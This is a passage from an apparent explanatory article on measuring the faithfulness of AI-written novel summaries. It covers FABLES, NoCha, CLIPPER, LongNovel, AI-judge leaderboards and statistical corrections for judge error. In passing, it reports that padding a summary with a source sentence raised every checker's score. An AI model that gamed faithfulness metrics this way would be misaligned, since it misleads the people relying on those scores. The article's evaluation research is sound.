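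Claude 3 Opus caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 31 faithful ones. This means 43% of its 72 flags were false alarms, and it missed two-fifths of the errors. GPT-4 Turbo caught 28 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 48 faithful ones.

Kim and colleagues examined Claude's mistakes and found that 23% involved information that wasn't part of the story, 21% called for common sense, and 13% were confusions between characters.

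GPT-4 Turbo was especially bad at checking its own summaries. It caught 3 of their 17 unfaithful claims, compared with 25 of 52 in the other models' summaries, and it didn't flag any of its own faithful claims. Writing style probably doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4 had reworded the claims from all five models. A model that misreads a scene when summarising a book may misread it again when checking the summary. Seventeen errors are too few to be sure, but using a different model as the checker is an easy precaution.

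### Have newer checkers done better?

The test of VeriTrail, the checker that works backwards through the intermediate summaries, comes closest to a rerun. Metropolitansky and Larson had a model summarise 22 of the *FABLES* books again and extracted 734 claims from the new summaries. Almost half repeated information that the original readers had accepted. The researchers labelled the rest themselves and counted partly supported claims as unsupported.

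| Method | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one negative verdict | 86.5% | 44.1% | 84.6% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Search for 15 chunks, judged by GPT-4o | 69.8% | 39.6% | 76.5% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 60.4% | 29.9% | 69.0% |
| AlignScore | 61.5% | 26.8% | 67.5% |
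| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole book | 31.2% | 33.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole book | 17.7% | 68.0% | 58.2% |

Giving the model the whole book worked best in the 2024 experiment but worst here. The choice of models probably explains much of the poor result. VeriTrail and the search method used GPT-4o to judge the claims, while the whole-book checkers were a small model, GPT-4.1 Mini, and an older one. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 98.7% of the supported claims but also most of the unsupported ones.

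VeriTrail's results are the best of these by a wide margin. With the stricter stopping rule, it caught seven in ten unsupported claims, and three in four of its flags were right. However, judging from the percentages, there were only about 96 unsupported claims, and the method's designers labelled many of the claims themselves.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun with models from 2026. Results on *LongNovel* suggest progress, but its errors are artificial. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tests checkers on text based on retrieved documents, still finds ample room for improvement and shows that a plain prompted model is competitive with more elaborate checkers.

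### Does rewording a summary change its score?

A checker should give similar scores to two summaries that mean the same thing. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested whether six widely used checkers do so, using 711 human-written summaries of science fiction stories (from SQuALITY), European human rights judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, swapping in synonyms, reducing its vocabulary, shortening it, introducing supposedly equivalent negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

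For each summary sentence, a program looked up the most similar source sentences and gave them to the checker along with the sentences around them. As in SummaC, it kept the highest score for each summary sentence and averaged these scores. The table gives average scores for the science fiction stories under five of the seven rewordings.

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Shortened | Negated | Sentence added |
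|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| UniEval | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Experts wrote the summaries scored in the first column, so most of the statements in them are presumably faithful. Yet the average score ranges from 0.03 to 0.68 depending on the checker. Such a score therefore shouldn't be read as the share of a summary that is faithful.

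AlignScore's average score fell by more than a third when the story summaries were shortened. Its scores changed more on the legal summaries, falling from 0.52 to 0.38 after paraphrasing. The trained version of SummaC fell from 0.33 to 0.21 on the same paraphrases. If two models summarise a judgment equally faithfully but one writes more like the original, these checkers could well rank that model higher. The averages understate how much individual scores change, because rises for some summaries cancel falls for others.

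The largest drops came from the negations, but they are the least convincing evidence. In one example from Mujahid and colleagues, the original summary says that certain neural networks learn from observations, usually from large datasets. The supposedly equivalent version says that they do not learn from observations, usually from small datasets. A checker should lower its score for this change. When the researchers ran an entailment model over the rewritten summaries, it found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, compared with at most about 5% for any other rewording. They reply that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if single sentences seem to contradict the original, which may be true of some summaries but not of their example.

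Inserting a sentence from the source raised every checker's average on the stories, so a model could raise its score by padding here too.

Mujahid and colleagues also found that, in the stories and the judgments, general claims (those that resemble many parts of the source) tended to score lower than specific ones. Similarly, readers of novels had trouble finding a quotation to support a theme. But the study has no human labels for faithfulness, so some of the general claims may have deserved their low scores. The sources are also short, averaging between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens, and the checkers would probably have more trouble with a novel.

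### What do leaderboards with AI judges measure?

Google's FACTS Grounding and Vectara's hallucination leaderboard are two of the best-known public leaderboards that rank models by how faithful their outputs are to a source. They use automatic checkers because there are too many outputs for people to label.

FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, and AI judges decide whether the answer fulfils the request and whether the document supports all of it. A second version with improved judges is now one of four tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which reports each model's accuracy with a 95% confidence interval. Such intervals usually account for sampling error but not for a judge's systematic mistakes. FACTS Grounding also applies the strict rule that one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so a long answer can fail because a supported claim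 was wrongly flagged.

Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, asks models to summarise articles from a private collection. Its own checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. According to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page, the collection now has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and Vectara last updated the ranking in May 2026. So the longest sources on both leaderboards are about a quarter as long as an average novel.

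For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people annotate 660 summaries from the leaderboard, chosen from passages on which five popular checkers often disagreed. HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 55.7% on these summaries, and the best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 57.7%. These figures are low partly because the selection removed most of the errors that every checker catches. Bao and colleagues report that checkers of this kind scored below 80% on ordinary test sets.

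Even so, the ten models ranked in roughly the same order under human annotation as on Vectara's leaderboard, with the same three at the top. A checker can be unreliable on hard cases and still separate good models from bad ones if its mistakes affect all the models about equally.

A model's rank also depends on what counts as an error. Bao and colleagues had a separate label for harmless additions, such as correct background knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only clear, unwanted errors counted, but joint seventh when doubtful and harmless ones counted too. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* sets aside sentences that need outside knowledge, and there the same model had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences, 3%, compared with 6% for GPT-5.

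Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) reviewed Vectara's leaderboard and proposed a different kind of judge, FaithJudge. Before judging a summary, the model reads other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the errors. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), its verdicts match human labels much more closely than those of specialised checkers or of a model that sees no examples. *FABLES* has the examples needed to do this for novels, since each book comes with five annotated summaries. For a new book, someone would first have to pay a reader to annotate summaries.

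Cues unrelated to the text can also sway AI judges. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked models to choose between two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program that copies sentences. They then repeated the comparison with correct authorship labels, swapped labels or an uninformative badge. The labels and badges shifted both the judges' choices and the reasons they gave, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that a judge relied on the text. The effect shrank markedly when judges first had to write notes quoting the source and then score the summaries from those notes alone. The judges compared overall quality, including fluency, so the effect may be smaller when they check only faithfulness. Hiding the name of the model that wrote a summary would remove at least one such cue.

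### What happens when errors are rare?

A checker's usefulness depends heavily on how common errors are. If 20 of 1,000 claims are unfaithful, a checker that catches 60% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones will flag 12 unfaithful claims and 49 faithful ones. Only 12 of the 61 flags would be right, and the reported error rate would be 6.1% instead of 2%. The 60% and 5% are illustrative, but close to the 59% and 4.7% that Claude 3 Opus achieved on the seven books.

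The same checker would do much better with less faithful summaries:

| True error rate | Reported error rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3% | 6% |
| 2% | 6.1% | 20% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 57% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 75% |

The checker's reported error rate is too high when errors are rare and too low when they are common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which false alarms and missed errors cancel out. For this checker, that point is a true error rate of 11.1%.

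In the *FABLES* experiment, Claude 3 Opus flagged 10.0% of the claims, close to the 9.5% that readers had rejected. Yet it missed 28 errors, so similar totals don't show that a checker is accurate. The totals did not match on the 141 claims from Claude's own summaries, where the checker flagged seven claims and missed the only error readers had found.

Rare errors also make it harder to tell models apart. If one model gets 2% of its claims wrong and another gets 4% wrong, the checker in the example flags 6.1% of the first model's claims and 7.2% of the second's, so the second model looks only slightly worse despite having twice the error rate.

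On Vectara's earlier leaderboard, which used HHEM-2.1, the best models had reported hallucination rates below 1%. An August 2025 copy at Ecosyste.ms lists the top model at 0.6% and the fifth at 0.9%. HHEM must have raised few false alarms on these short summaries, since more would have pushed every model's rate up. But the rates don't measure how many errors it missed. If HHEM caught half of all hallucinated summaries and raised no false alarms, the top model's true rate would be 1.2%. If it missed one model's errors slightly more often than another's, that could reverse a gap of 0.3 points.

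### Can a small human-labelled sample correct the result?

If someone knows how often a checker makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Sensitivity is another name for recall on unfaithful claims, and specificity is the share of faithful claims that the checker passes. The flags consist of caught errors and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

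Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.061 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.011 ÷ 0.55, which is 2%. The formula dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, where tests for rare diseases have the same problem. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges and estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled.

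The formula assumes that the human labels are right, which is doubtful if people miss as many errors as they did in *STORYSUMM*. It also assumes that the checker is better than guessing, so that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Most importantly, it assumes that the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on the new claims as on the labelled ones. The two sets don't need to have the same share of unfaithful claims, so researchers can deliberately fill the labelled sample with such claims, which are otherwise hard to collect.

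Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They used a tenth of the votes to calibrate the judge, GPT-4.1 Mini, and took the true win rate from the rest. The method's 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

When errors are rare, this uncertainty makes the corrected rate unreliable. If the specificity in the example were 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 0.2%; at 96%, it would be 3.8%. Estimating the specificity to within one point either way would take about 1,800 faithful claims with human labels, but the seven *FABLES* books supplied only 654.

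Researchers may then do better to drop the checker and use the human labels directly. Suppose people label 200 random claims, and 2% of all claims are unfaithful. The labels alone estimate the error rate to within roughly 1.9 percentage points either way. If the researchers instead use the labels to calibrate the checker, the margin is about 5.7 points, even if the checker judges an unlimited number of claims. Both margins are approximate, since 200 claims would contain only about four errors.

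Lee and colleagues work out when an AI judge with correction beats human labels alone. If half of all items are errors, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%. If only 2% are errors, it would need about 98% for both, by the same formula. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 Mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

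#### Using one correction for several models

Calibrating a checker once and applying the same correction to every model saves the expense of labelling claims for each new one. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can badly distort comparisons between models if the judge is better at grading one model's answers than another's. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which measures the judge's quality, and a small denominator magnifies the distortion.

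In Fiedler's test with biology questions, this measure of quality was 0.09 when Mistral Large judged one model's answers and 0.38 when it judged another's. In one comparison, the shared correction gave the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. In simulations where the judge was weak and this measure differed greatly between the two models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

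The *FABLES* counts suggest that book summaries have the same problem. The table applies the same correction, based on Claude 3 Opus's overall sensitivity and specificity, to the claims from every model's summaries.

| Summaries by | Unfaithful according to readers | Flagged by Claude 3 Opus | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.7% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 12.6% |
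| Mixtral | 11.1% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.7% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.5% | 15.0% | 18.8% |

The correction works well for Claude's summaries but makes the estimates for GPT-4 and Mixtral worse. Readers rejected a larger share of Mixtral's claims than of GPT-4's, yet after correction GPT-4 appears to make twice as many errors as Mixtral. The checker wrongly flagged 10 of GPT-4's 152 faithful claims but only 3 of Mixtral's 144, and it also caught a larger share of GPT-4's errors. Some of the difference may be chance because the numbers are small, but a developer with a sample this size would face the same uncertainty.

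Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. An alternative, called PPI++, starts from human labels for the model in question and uses the checker only to adjust them:

estimate = rate among labelled claims + λ × (checker's rate on all claims − checker's rate on labelled claims)

The weight λ is larger when the checker's verdicts track the human labels closely, so a poor checker has little influence. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed reliable where the shared correction failed. However, it needs labelled claims for every model. Lee and colleagues also point out that methods of this type give wrong results if the share of errors in the labelled claims differs from the share in the rest.

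The adjustment also adds little precision when errors are rare and the checker is mediocre. With 200 labelled claims, a true error rate of 2% and the checker from the example, the adjusted estimate would be about as precise as one from 223 human labels without a checker.

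## What do tests with deliberately written false claims show?

Errors in real summaries are uncommon, and readers disagree about some of them. Kim and colleagues needed readers to label 866 claims to collect 69 clearly unfaithful ones for their checker experiment. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing false claims themselves or planting errors in accurate summaries. They then know which items are false and can make these half of the test.

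### Pairs of nearly identical claims

Karpinska and colleagues built a test of this kind for whole novels. NoCha (short for "a novel challenge") consists of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. The pairs came from 23 people who had read the books, most of them freelancers paid $3 to $5 a pair. For each pair, they wrote a true claim and then a false one about the same event or character. In one pair about the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. In the book, the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

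A model reads the whole book and one claim, explains its reasoning and answers true or false. It judges the other claim in the pair separately and gets credit only if both answers are right. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right (0.5 × 0.5). A model that calls every claim true scores zero, and small models did worse than guessing because they leaned towards answering true. Gemma-10M, for example, accepted 77.5% of the true claims but rejected only 18.7% of the false ones, and got 7.5% of pairs right.

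Pair scoring also gives no credit for some answers that are right by luck. One model rejected the true claim about Nusis, and its explanation was that the key did not come from a chest belonging to a character named Rona. It also rejected the false claim, but without objecting to the chest, which both claims mention. Scoring each claim separately would have given the model half marks even though it got the scene wrong.

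The method works only if the model is given the two claims separately. *SciTrue* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims, got 73.0% of pairs right when it judged each claim by itself, and 93.5% when it used the fact that exactly one claim in each pair is true. The 73.0% figure is the relevant one for real summaries, because their claims don't come paired with false versions.

To check the answers, Karpinska and colleagues hired other people who had read six of the books. These readers gave the expected label to 148 of 152 claims, or 97.4%. GPT-4o, the best model in the original experiment, labelled 76.7% of single claims correctly. The gap is even larger for pairs of claims. GPT-4o got 55.8% of pairs right, while the readers would have got about 95% right if their mistakes were independent.

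The table gives percentages for the six commercial models. The last column is the share of correctly labelled claims for which the model's explanation was wrong.

| Model | Pairs right | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 21.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4 | 82.2 | 64.7 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1 | 59.7 | 83.7 | 28.3 |
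| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 | 55.3 | 83.5 | not examined |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2 | 57.2 | 78.8 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2 | 51.7 | 78.1 | 65.9 |

Some books were too long for GPT-4o, and the Gemini models refused to process others, so the models were not all tested on the same pairs. The scores barely change when only the 354 pairs that all six models attempted are counted.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected more false claims than GPT-4o, but it also rejected 45% of the true ones. Used to check real summaries, where most claims are true, it would have raised many false alarms. Some of these came from reading too literally. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, a ghost named Clover plays music to cheer up her granddaughter and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim that Clover is benevolent, on the grounds that the book never explicitly says so.

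#### How much of the book does a claim depend on?

Readers sorted 121 pairs by how much text it takes to verify them. The six models together got 59.8% right when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6% when a longer passage was needed, and 41.6% when the claim required reasoning over the whole book. It makes sense that accuracy falls as more text is needed, but only 15 pairs were in the one-or-two-sentence group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

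The 59.8% is surprisingly low. In a popular test called "needle in a haystack", researchers insert a sentence into a long text and ask a model to find it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on the basic version with text about as long as a novel. The inserted sentence is easy to spot because it is unrelated to the text around it, while the sentence needed to check a claim about a novel is one of thousands about the same people.

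Search helped mainly with the easy pairs, which could be checked against one or two sentences. Given the 50 passages that best matched a claim, GPT-4o got 73.3% of these pairs right, but only 41.4% of those that required the whole book.

Accuracy also varied by genre. The models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on real-world knowledge when a story is set in the real world. The speculative books were also the longest, but length can't be the whole explanation, since the historical novels were longer than the contemporary ones and the models still did better on them.

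#### Right answers with wrong explanations

Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for claims about seven books they knew. No model reliably gave correct reasons, even when its label was correct. For example, a false claim about Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound* says that Grace calls Levi to help her get rid of a body. In the book, she calls Levi's brother, Tyson, so GPT-4o was right to reject the claim. But it quoted as evidence a sentence in which Tyson grabs the narrator by the neck, and neither the sentence nor the event is in the book.

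A wrong explanation can also hide the error. Another false claim about *Inheritance* calls Owen Poole the cousin of a man named Trey, when he is the cousin of the heroine, Sonya. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the claim for the wrong reason, that Owen doesn't try to solve the book's mystery, and repeated the mistake about the cousins as fact. An editor who relied on this explanation would have corrected the wrong part of the claim.

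So the 55.8% figure overstates how often GPT-4o correctly identified what made a claim true or false. A correct label may be enough for a developer who only wants an error rate, but someone fixing a summary also needs to know why a claim is wrong.

### How much have models improved?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led on NoCha, judging 67.4% of pairs correctly. That was nearly 12 points above GPT-4o's original score. The models of late 2026 very probably score higher.

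*Narrative World Model* (2026) tested models with questions about long fiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175 of 176 questions correctly when it received the chapter containing the answer, but only 17.6% when it received passages from an ordinary search. Claude Opus 4.8 got similar results, including a perfect score with the right chapters, but it had also vetted the questions. Current models can evidently understand a chapter of fiction very well once they have the right one.

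*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested flagship models from six companies on questions whose evidence was either presented cleanly or buried in a lot of other text. All six still did worse when the evidence was buried. Claude Fable 5's score fell from 89.4% to 77.9%, and GPT-5.6's from 82.9% to 78.9%. Neither test asks a model to reject a plausible false statement about a novel, so the results can't replace new NoCha scores.

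### Can language models write the false claims?

NoCha relies on people who have read the books to write its pairs of true and false claims. For *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) had language models write the pairs instead. They wanted thousands of claims, enough to train other models to check such claims.

A model that can't reliably check claims about a book also has trouble writing them. When researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a book and asked for true and false claims about it, only 26.9% of the 52 claims they inspected were free of faults. In 28.9%, the accompanying reasoning cited the wrong chapters, and 11.5% were invalid, often because a supposedly false claim was true.

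CLIPPER first compresses the book:

1. Claude outlines the book chapter by chapter, listing five to seven main events for each. GPT-4o writes a short summary of the whole book.
2. Claude picks two or three events from the outlines and writes a true claim, a false version of it and reasoning that cites the relevant chapters.
3. Claude removes duplicates, and GPT-4o removes claims that don't fit the outlines.

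The outlines are about a tenth as long as the books, which average 90,000 tokens. In one pair, the true claim says a spaceship's crew explores a planet by jet boat without landing the ship, and the false claim says they land it. Of 66 claims made this way, 83.3% had no faults and 9.1% were invalid. Each claim cost about five cents, compared with $1.70 for one written by a person.

Pham and colleagues produced 19,000 claims about 479 books from Project Gutenberg and used most of them to train three small models. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right before and after training. The CLIPPER test uses books that were not in the training data.

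| Model | CLIPPER, before | CLIPPER, after | NoCha, before | NoCha, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 76.0 | 16.5 | 32.2 |
| ProLong 8B | 34.5 | 75.0 | 16.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.0 | 73.9 | 24.1 | 32.4 |

About a third of the improvement carried over to the claims that people had written. Even that may overstate the benefit, because all three models started below the 25% expected from guessing, and a model can reach 25% just by learning not to favour one answer, without understanding novels any better. On NoCha, all three scored only about seven points above guessing after training.

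Pham and colleagues think the outlines are the reason. Claims written from an outline cover the main events it lists, while people who know a novel often write about details an outline would leave out. Their control experiment fits this explanation. They trained ProLong on claims about very short stories, averaging 742 tokens, and it still got 63.0% of the CLIPPER pairs right, but it got only 24.1% on NoCha, no better than guessing. A model can therefore do fairly well on machine-written claims without gaining any measurable ability to judge human-written ones.

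A larger model may benefit more. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* trained a 14-billion-parameter model on CLIPPER claims and questions about stories. Given a summary of the book and the same retrieved passages, the model's score on the public part of NoCha rose from 16–27%, depending on the number of passages, to 48–51%. But the percentages imply that this part has only 63 pairs. The pairs are about classic novels, which the model may already have known and which could overlap with CLIPPER's training books.

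After training, models were still less accurate on false claims than on true ones. On book-level claims, the trained Qwen model accepted 97 false claims and rejected 37 true ones. Most of the false claims it accepted changed an event or a person from the book.

### Do longer texts hide errors better?

*LongNovel* tests whole summaries, rather than single claims as NoCha and CLIPPER do. Its source texts come from Chinese novels and the English chapters in *BookSum*, in four lengths from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. The test set has 600 summaries, half of them unfaithful.

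Models produced some of the unfaithful summaries by rewriting accurate human ones to include one to three of the benchmark's eight types of error. In a rewritten summary of *Sense and Sensibility*, Fanny persuades her husband to provide generously for his sisters, when in the novel she talks him out of it. Elinor also becomes attached to Robert Ferrars instead of his brother Edward.

The other errors are natural, meaning they arose in ordinary summaries written by GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o. Two other models scored these summaries for consistency with the source, and a third made the final decision. Judging from the published counts, 156 of the 300 unfaithful summaries have planted errors and 144 have natural ones.

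*LongNovel* concludes that performance declines as texts get longer. The table gives balanced accuracy for the commercial models, when asked directly for a verdict.

| Model | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
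| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The three weakest models at 100,000 tokens fit the conclusion, but GPT-5.2 does best at 64,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-v4-flash doesn't decline at all. DeepSeek-v4-flash's rise of 4.5 points doesn't prove that long texts make the task easier. With 200 summaries at each of the two shorter lengths and only 100 at each of the longer ones, the change in a model's score from the shortest to the longest texts has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 11 points either way. Of the five changes, only DeepSeek-r1's fall of 9.5 points exceeds its margin, and it barely does so.

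The mix of errors also changes with length. By the same counts, planted errors make up 61% of the unfaithful summaries at 32,000 tokens and 40% at 100,000. If one kind of error is easier to find than the other, this change in the mix could explain some of the apparent effect of length.

Still, the drops for the two older DeepSeek models follow a plausible pattern. DeepSeek-v3 caught 58% of the unfaithful summaries at 16,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000, while it accepted nearly all the faithful ones at both lengths. This would be expected if the model missed evidence in longer texts and accepted summaries when it found nothing to contradict them.

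Karpinska and colleagues tested the effect of length more cleanly, using four short-story collections. They tested the same claims twice, first with only the relevant story (about 21,000 tokens on average) and then with the entire collection (about 129,000). For one collection, the share of pairs Claude 3 Opus got right was 44.5 percentage points lower when it had the entire collection. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had smaller but substantial drops, while the Gemini models were fairly robust. Extra text clearly hurt some models in 2024, but DeepSeek-v4-flash's scores suggest that the problem isn't inherent in long texts.

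#### Splitting the summary doesn't always help

*LongNovel* also tried splitting each summary into small pieces and checking each against the part of the novel it seemed to match. A summary failed if any piece failed after a second check against the full text, so one wrongly rejected piece was enough to fail a faithful summary. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, balanced accuracy at 64,000 tokens was 0.830, slightly better than without splitting. With DeepSeek-v3 it was 0.510, barely better than guessing, because the model rejected 84% of the faithful summaries.

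#### Which errors do models miss?

GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the number errors in *LongNovel* but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. False causes were also among the hardest errors for most models to identify. A wrong number contradicts a particular sentence in the book, but to detect that a summary has swapped two events, a model has to work out when each one happens.

These figures count an error as found only if the model's explanation mentions it. GPT-5.2 flagged about three-quarters of the unfaithful summaries, so it must often have rejected a summary for one error and overlooked another. A high balanced accuracy therefore doesn't mean a model finds most of the errors in a summary. The weakness with chronology matters in practice because readers of the *FABLES* summaries often complained about the order of events.

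A model checking a summary can also miss a wrong number if the book contains a similar one. In one Chinese novel, an emperor leads 40,000 troops to put down a rebellion, and another commander has already left for a different war with 70,000. DeepSeek-v4 gave full marks to a summary in which the emperor sent 70,000 troops against the rebels.

### Does catching a planted error predict catching a natural one?

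NoCha and *FABLES* both tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo with whole books. People wrote NoCha's false claims to be hard, while the false claims in *FABLES* were mistakes that models had made in summaries.

| Model | False claims caught, NoCha | False claims caught, *FABLES* | True claims wrongly flagged, NoCha | True claims wrongly flagged, *FABLES* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.7% | 59.4% | 17.8% | 4.7% |
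| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.8% | 40.6% | 42.8% | 7.3% |

Claude has higher balanced accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo on both tests, by 73% to 68% on NoCha and by 77% to 67% on *FABLES*. But someone choosing the model that caught the most false claims on NoCha would have picked GPT-4 Turbo, which missed three-fifths of the natural errors in *FABLES*. Both models also raised far more false alarms on NoCha than on *FABLES*, presumably because NoCha's true claims are harder to verify than ordinary summary sentences. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the books differed and the prompts and model versions may have too. It suggests that a test with written claims can show which checker is better overall, but not how many errors it will miss or how many false alarms it will raise on real summaries.

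One reason to expect a difference is that natural errors don't occur in the proportions researchers choose. *LongNovel* deliberately balances its eight error types. *HALoGEN* (2025) found that 83% of the errors in summaries by the more capable models came from mishandling the source and 17% from adding outside facts. A test full of invented events would therefore give too much weight to a fairly uncommon kind of mistake. Many NoCha pairs swap details within the story, which is closer to what models get wrong.

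Natural errors also often occur together. *HAD* (2025), which trains models to find errors in generated text, handles only one faulty stretch at a time, though it acknowledges that real outputs often contain several and that artificial errors can't fully capture the variety of natural ones. In machine translation, natural errors can be fundamentally different from those made by changing a few words in a good translation. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) reviews earlier work on translations that get stuck repeating themselves or lose all connection to the original.

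Planted errors may also carry traces of the model that wrote them. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) trained detectors on errors that one model had planted in dialogue, then tested them on errors from other models. In the worst case, F1 fell from 0.977 to 0.651, apparently because the detector had learned to recognise patterns in the first model's writing along with the errors.

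This doesn't always happen. *HalluPeer* (2026) planted errors in scientific peer reviews and found that changing the model that planted them shifted F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 on its main detection task. It also tested a detector trained only on planted errors against 1,161 real reviews, and the detector caught all 20 genuine errors that people had found in them.

That is the best evidence that the skill carries over, but the detector also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors. It would have raised about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags would have been right. The test also had only 20 genuine errors, and a detector that misses one in ten would still have a 12% chance of catching them all. Peer reviews and the papers they discuss are also much shorter than novels.

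*LongNovel* contains both kinds of error, so it could have tested the question for fiction, but its main results combine them. Adding planted errors to the training data raised the balanced accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B from 0.577 to 0.773 at 16,000 tokens. About half of the unfaithful test summaries have errors planted in the same way, so the model may have improved mostly on those.

Even separate scores would need careful interpretation, because the labels in the natural half of the test are less certain. AI models supplied these labels, and people checked only 204 of the 600 test summaries, comparing an unfaithful summary with a faithful one each time. A summary also counts as faithful if it scores 3 or more out of 5 for consistency. One with a subtle mistake could easily score a 4, and a checker that noticed the mistake would then lose points.

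Developers may have no practical alternative to planted errors. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) prefers natural errors in principle but points out that developers rarely have enough of them early on, and that programmers routinely invent test cases. This is a good reason to use planted errors to find a checker's weaknesses. A checker that accepts a summary with Robert Ferrars in place of Edward will probably miss subtler mistakes too, but passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a checker will catch them.

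To train NoCha's writers, Karpinska and colleagues gave them a false claim by a model, sometimes one from the *FABLES* summaries, and asked for a true counterpart. About 30% of the pairs in NoCha contain a model's claim. Researchers could combine the two approaches by using only mistakes that models had made in real summaries. They would then have natural errors with known answers, and as many true claims as false ones, but they would still need readers to find the mistakes first.

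## Does the summary select the right content from the whole book?

Checking every claim in a summary does not reveal what the summary leaves out. In *FABLES*, one reader accepted most of the claims in a summary by GPT-4 but found that it skipped many important plot points: "If I hadn't read the book, I would not understand this summary."

Omissions are also harder to check for than false claims. A checker can compare a false claim with the book, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026). Before anyone can check for omissions, someone has to decide what the summary should have contained.

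### How saying less can raise a score

Suppose a murder mystery has ten key events. A model's summary mentions eight of them and makes 24 claims, of which 21 are faithful. The table shows what happens if the model changes this summary in one of three ways. The numbers are invented.

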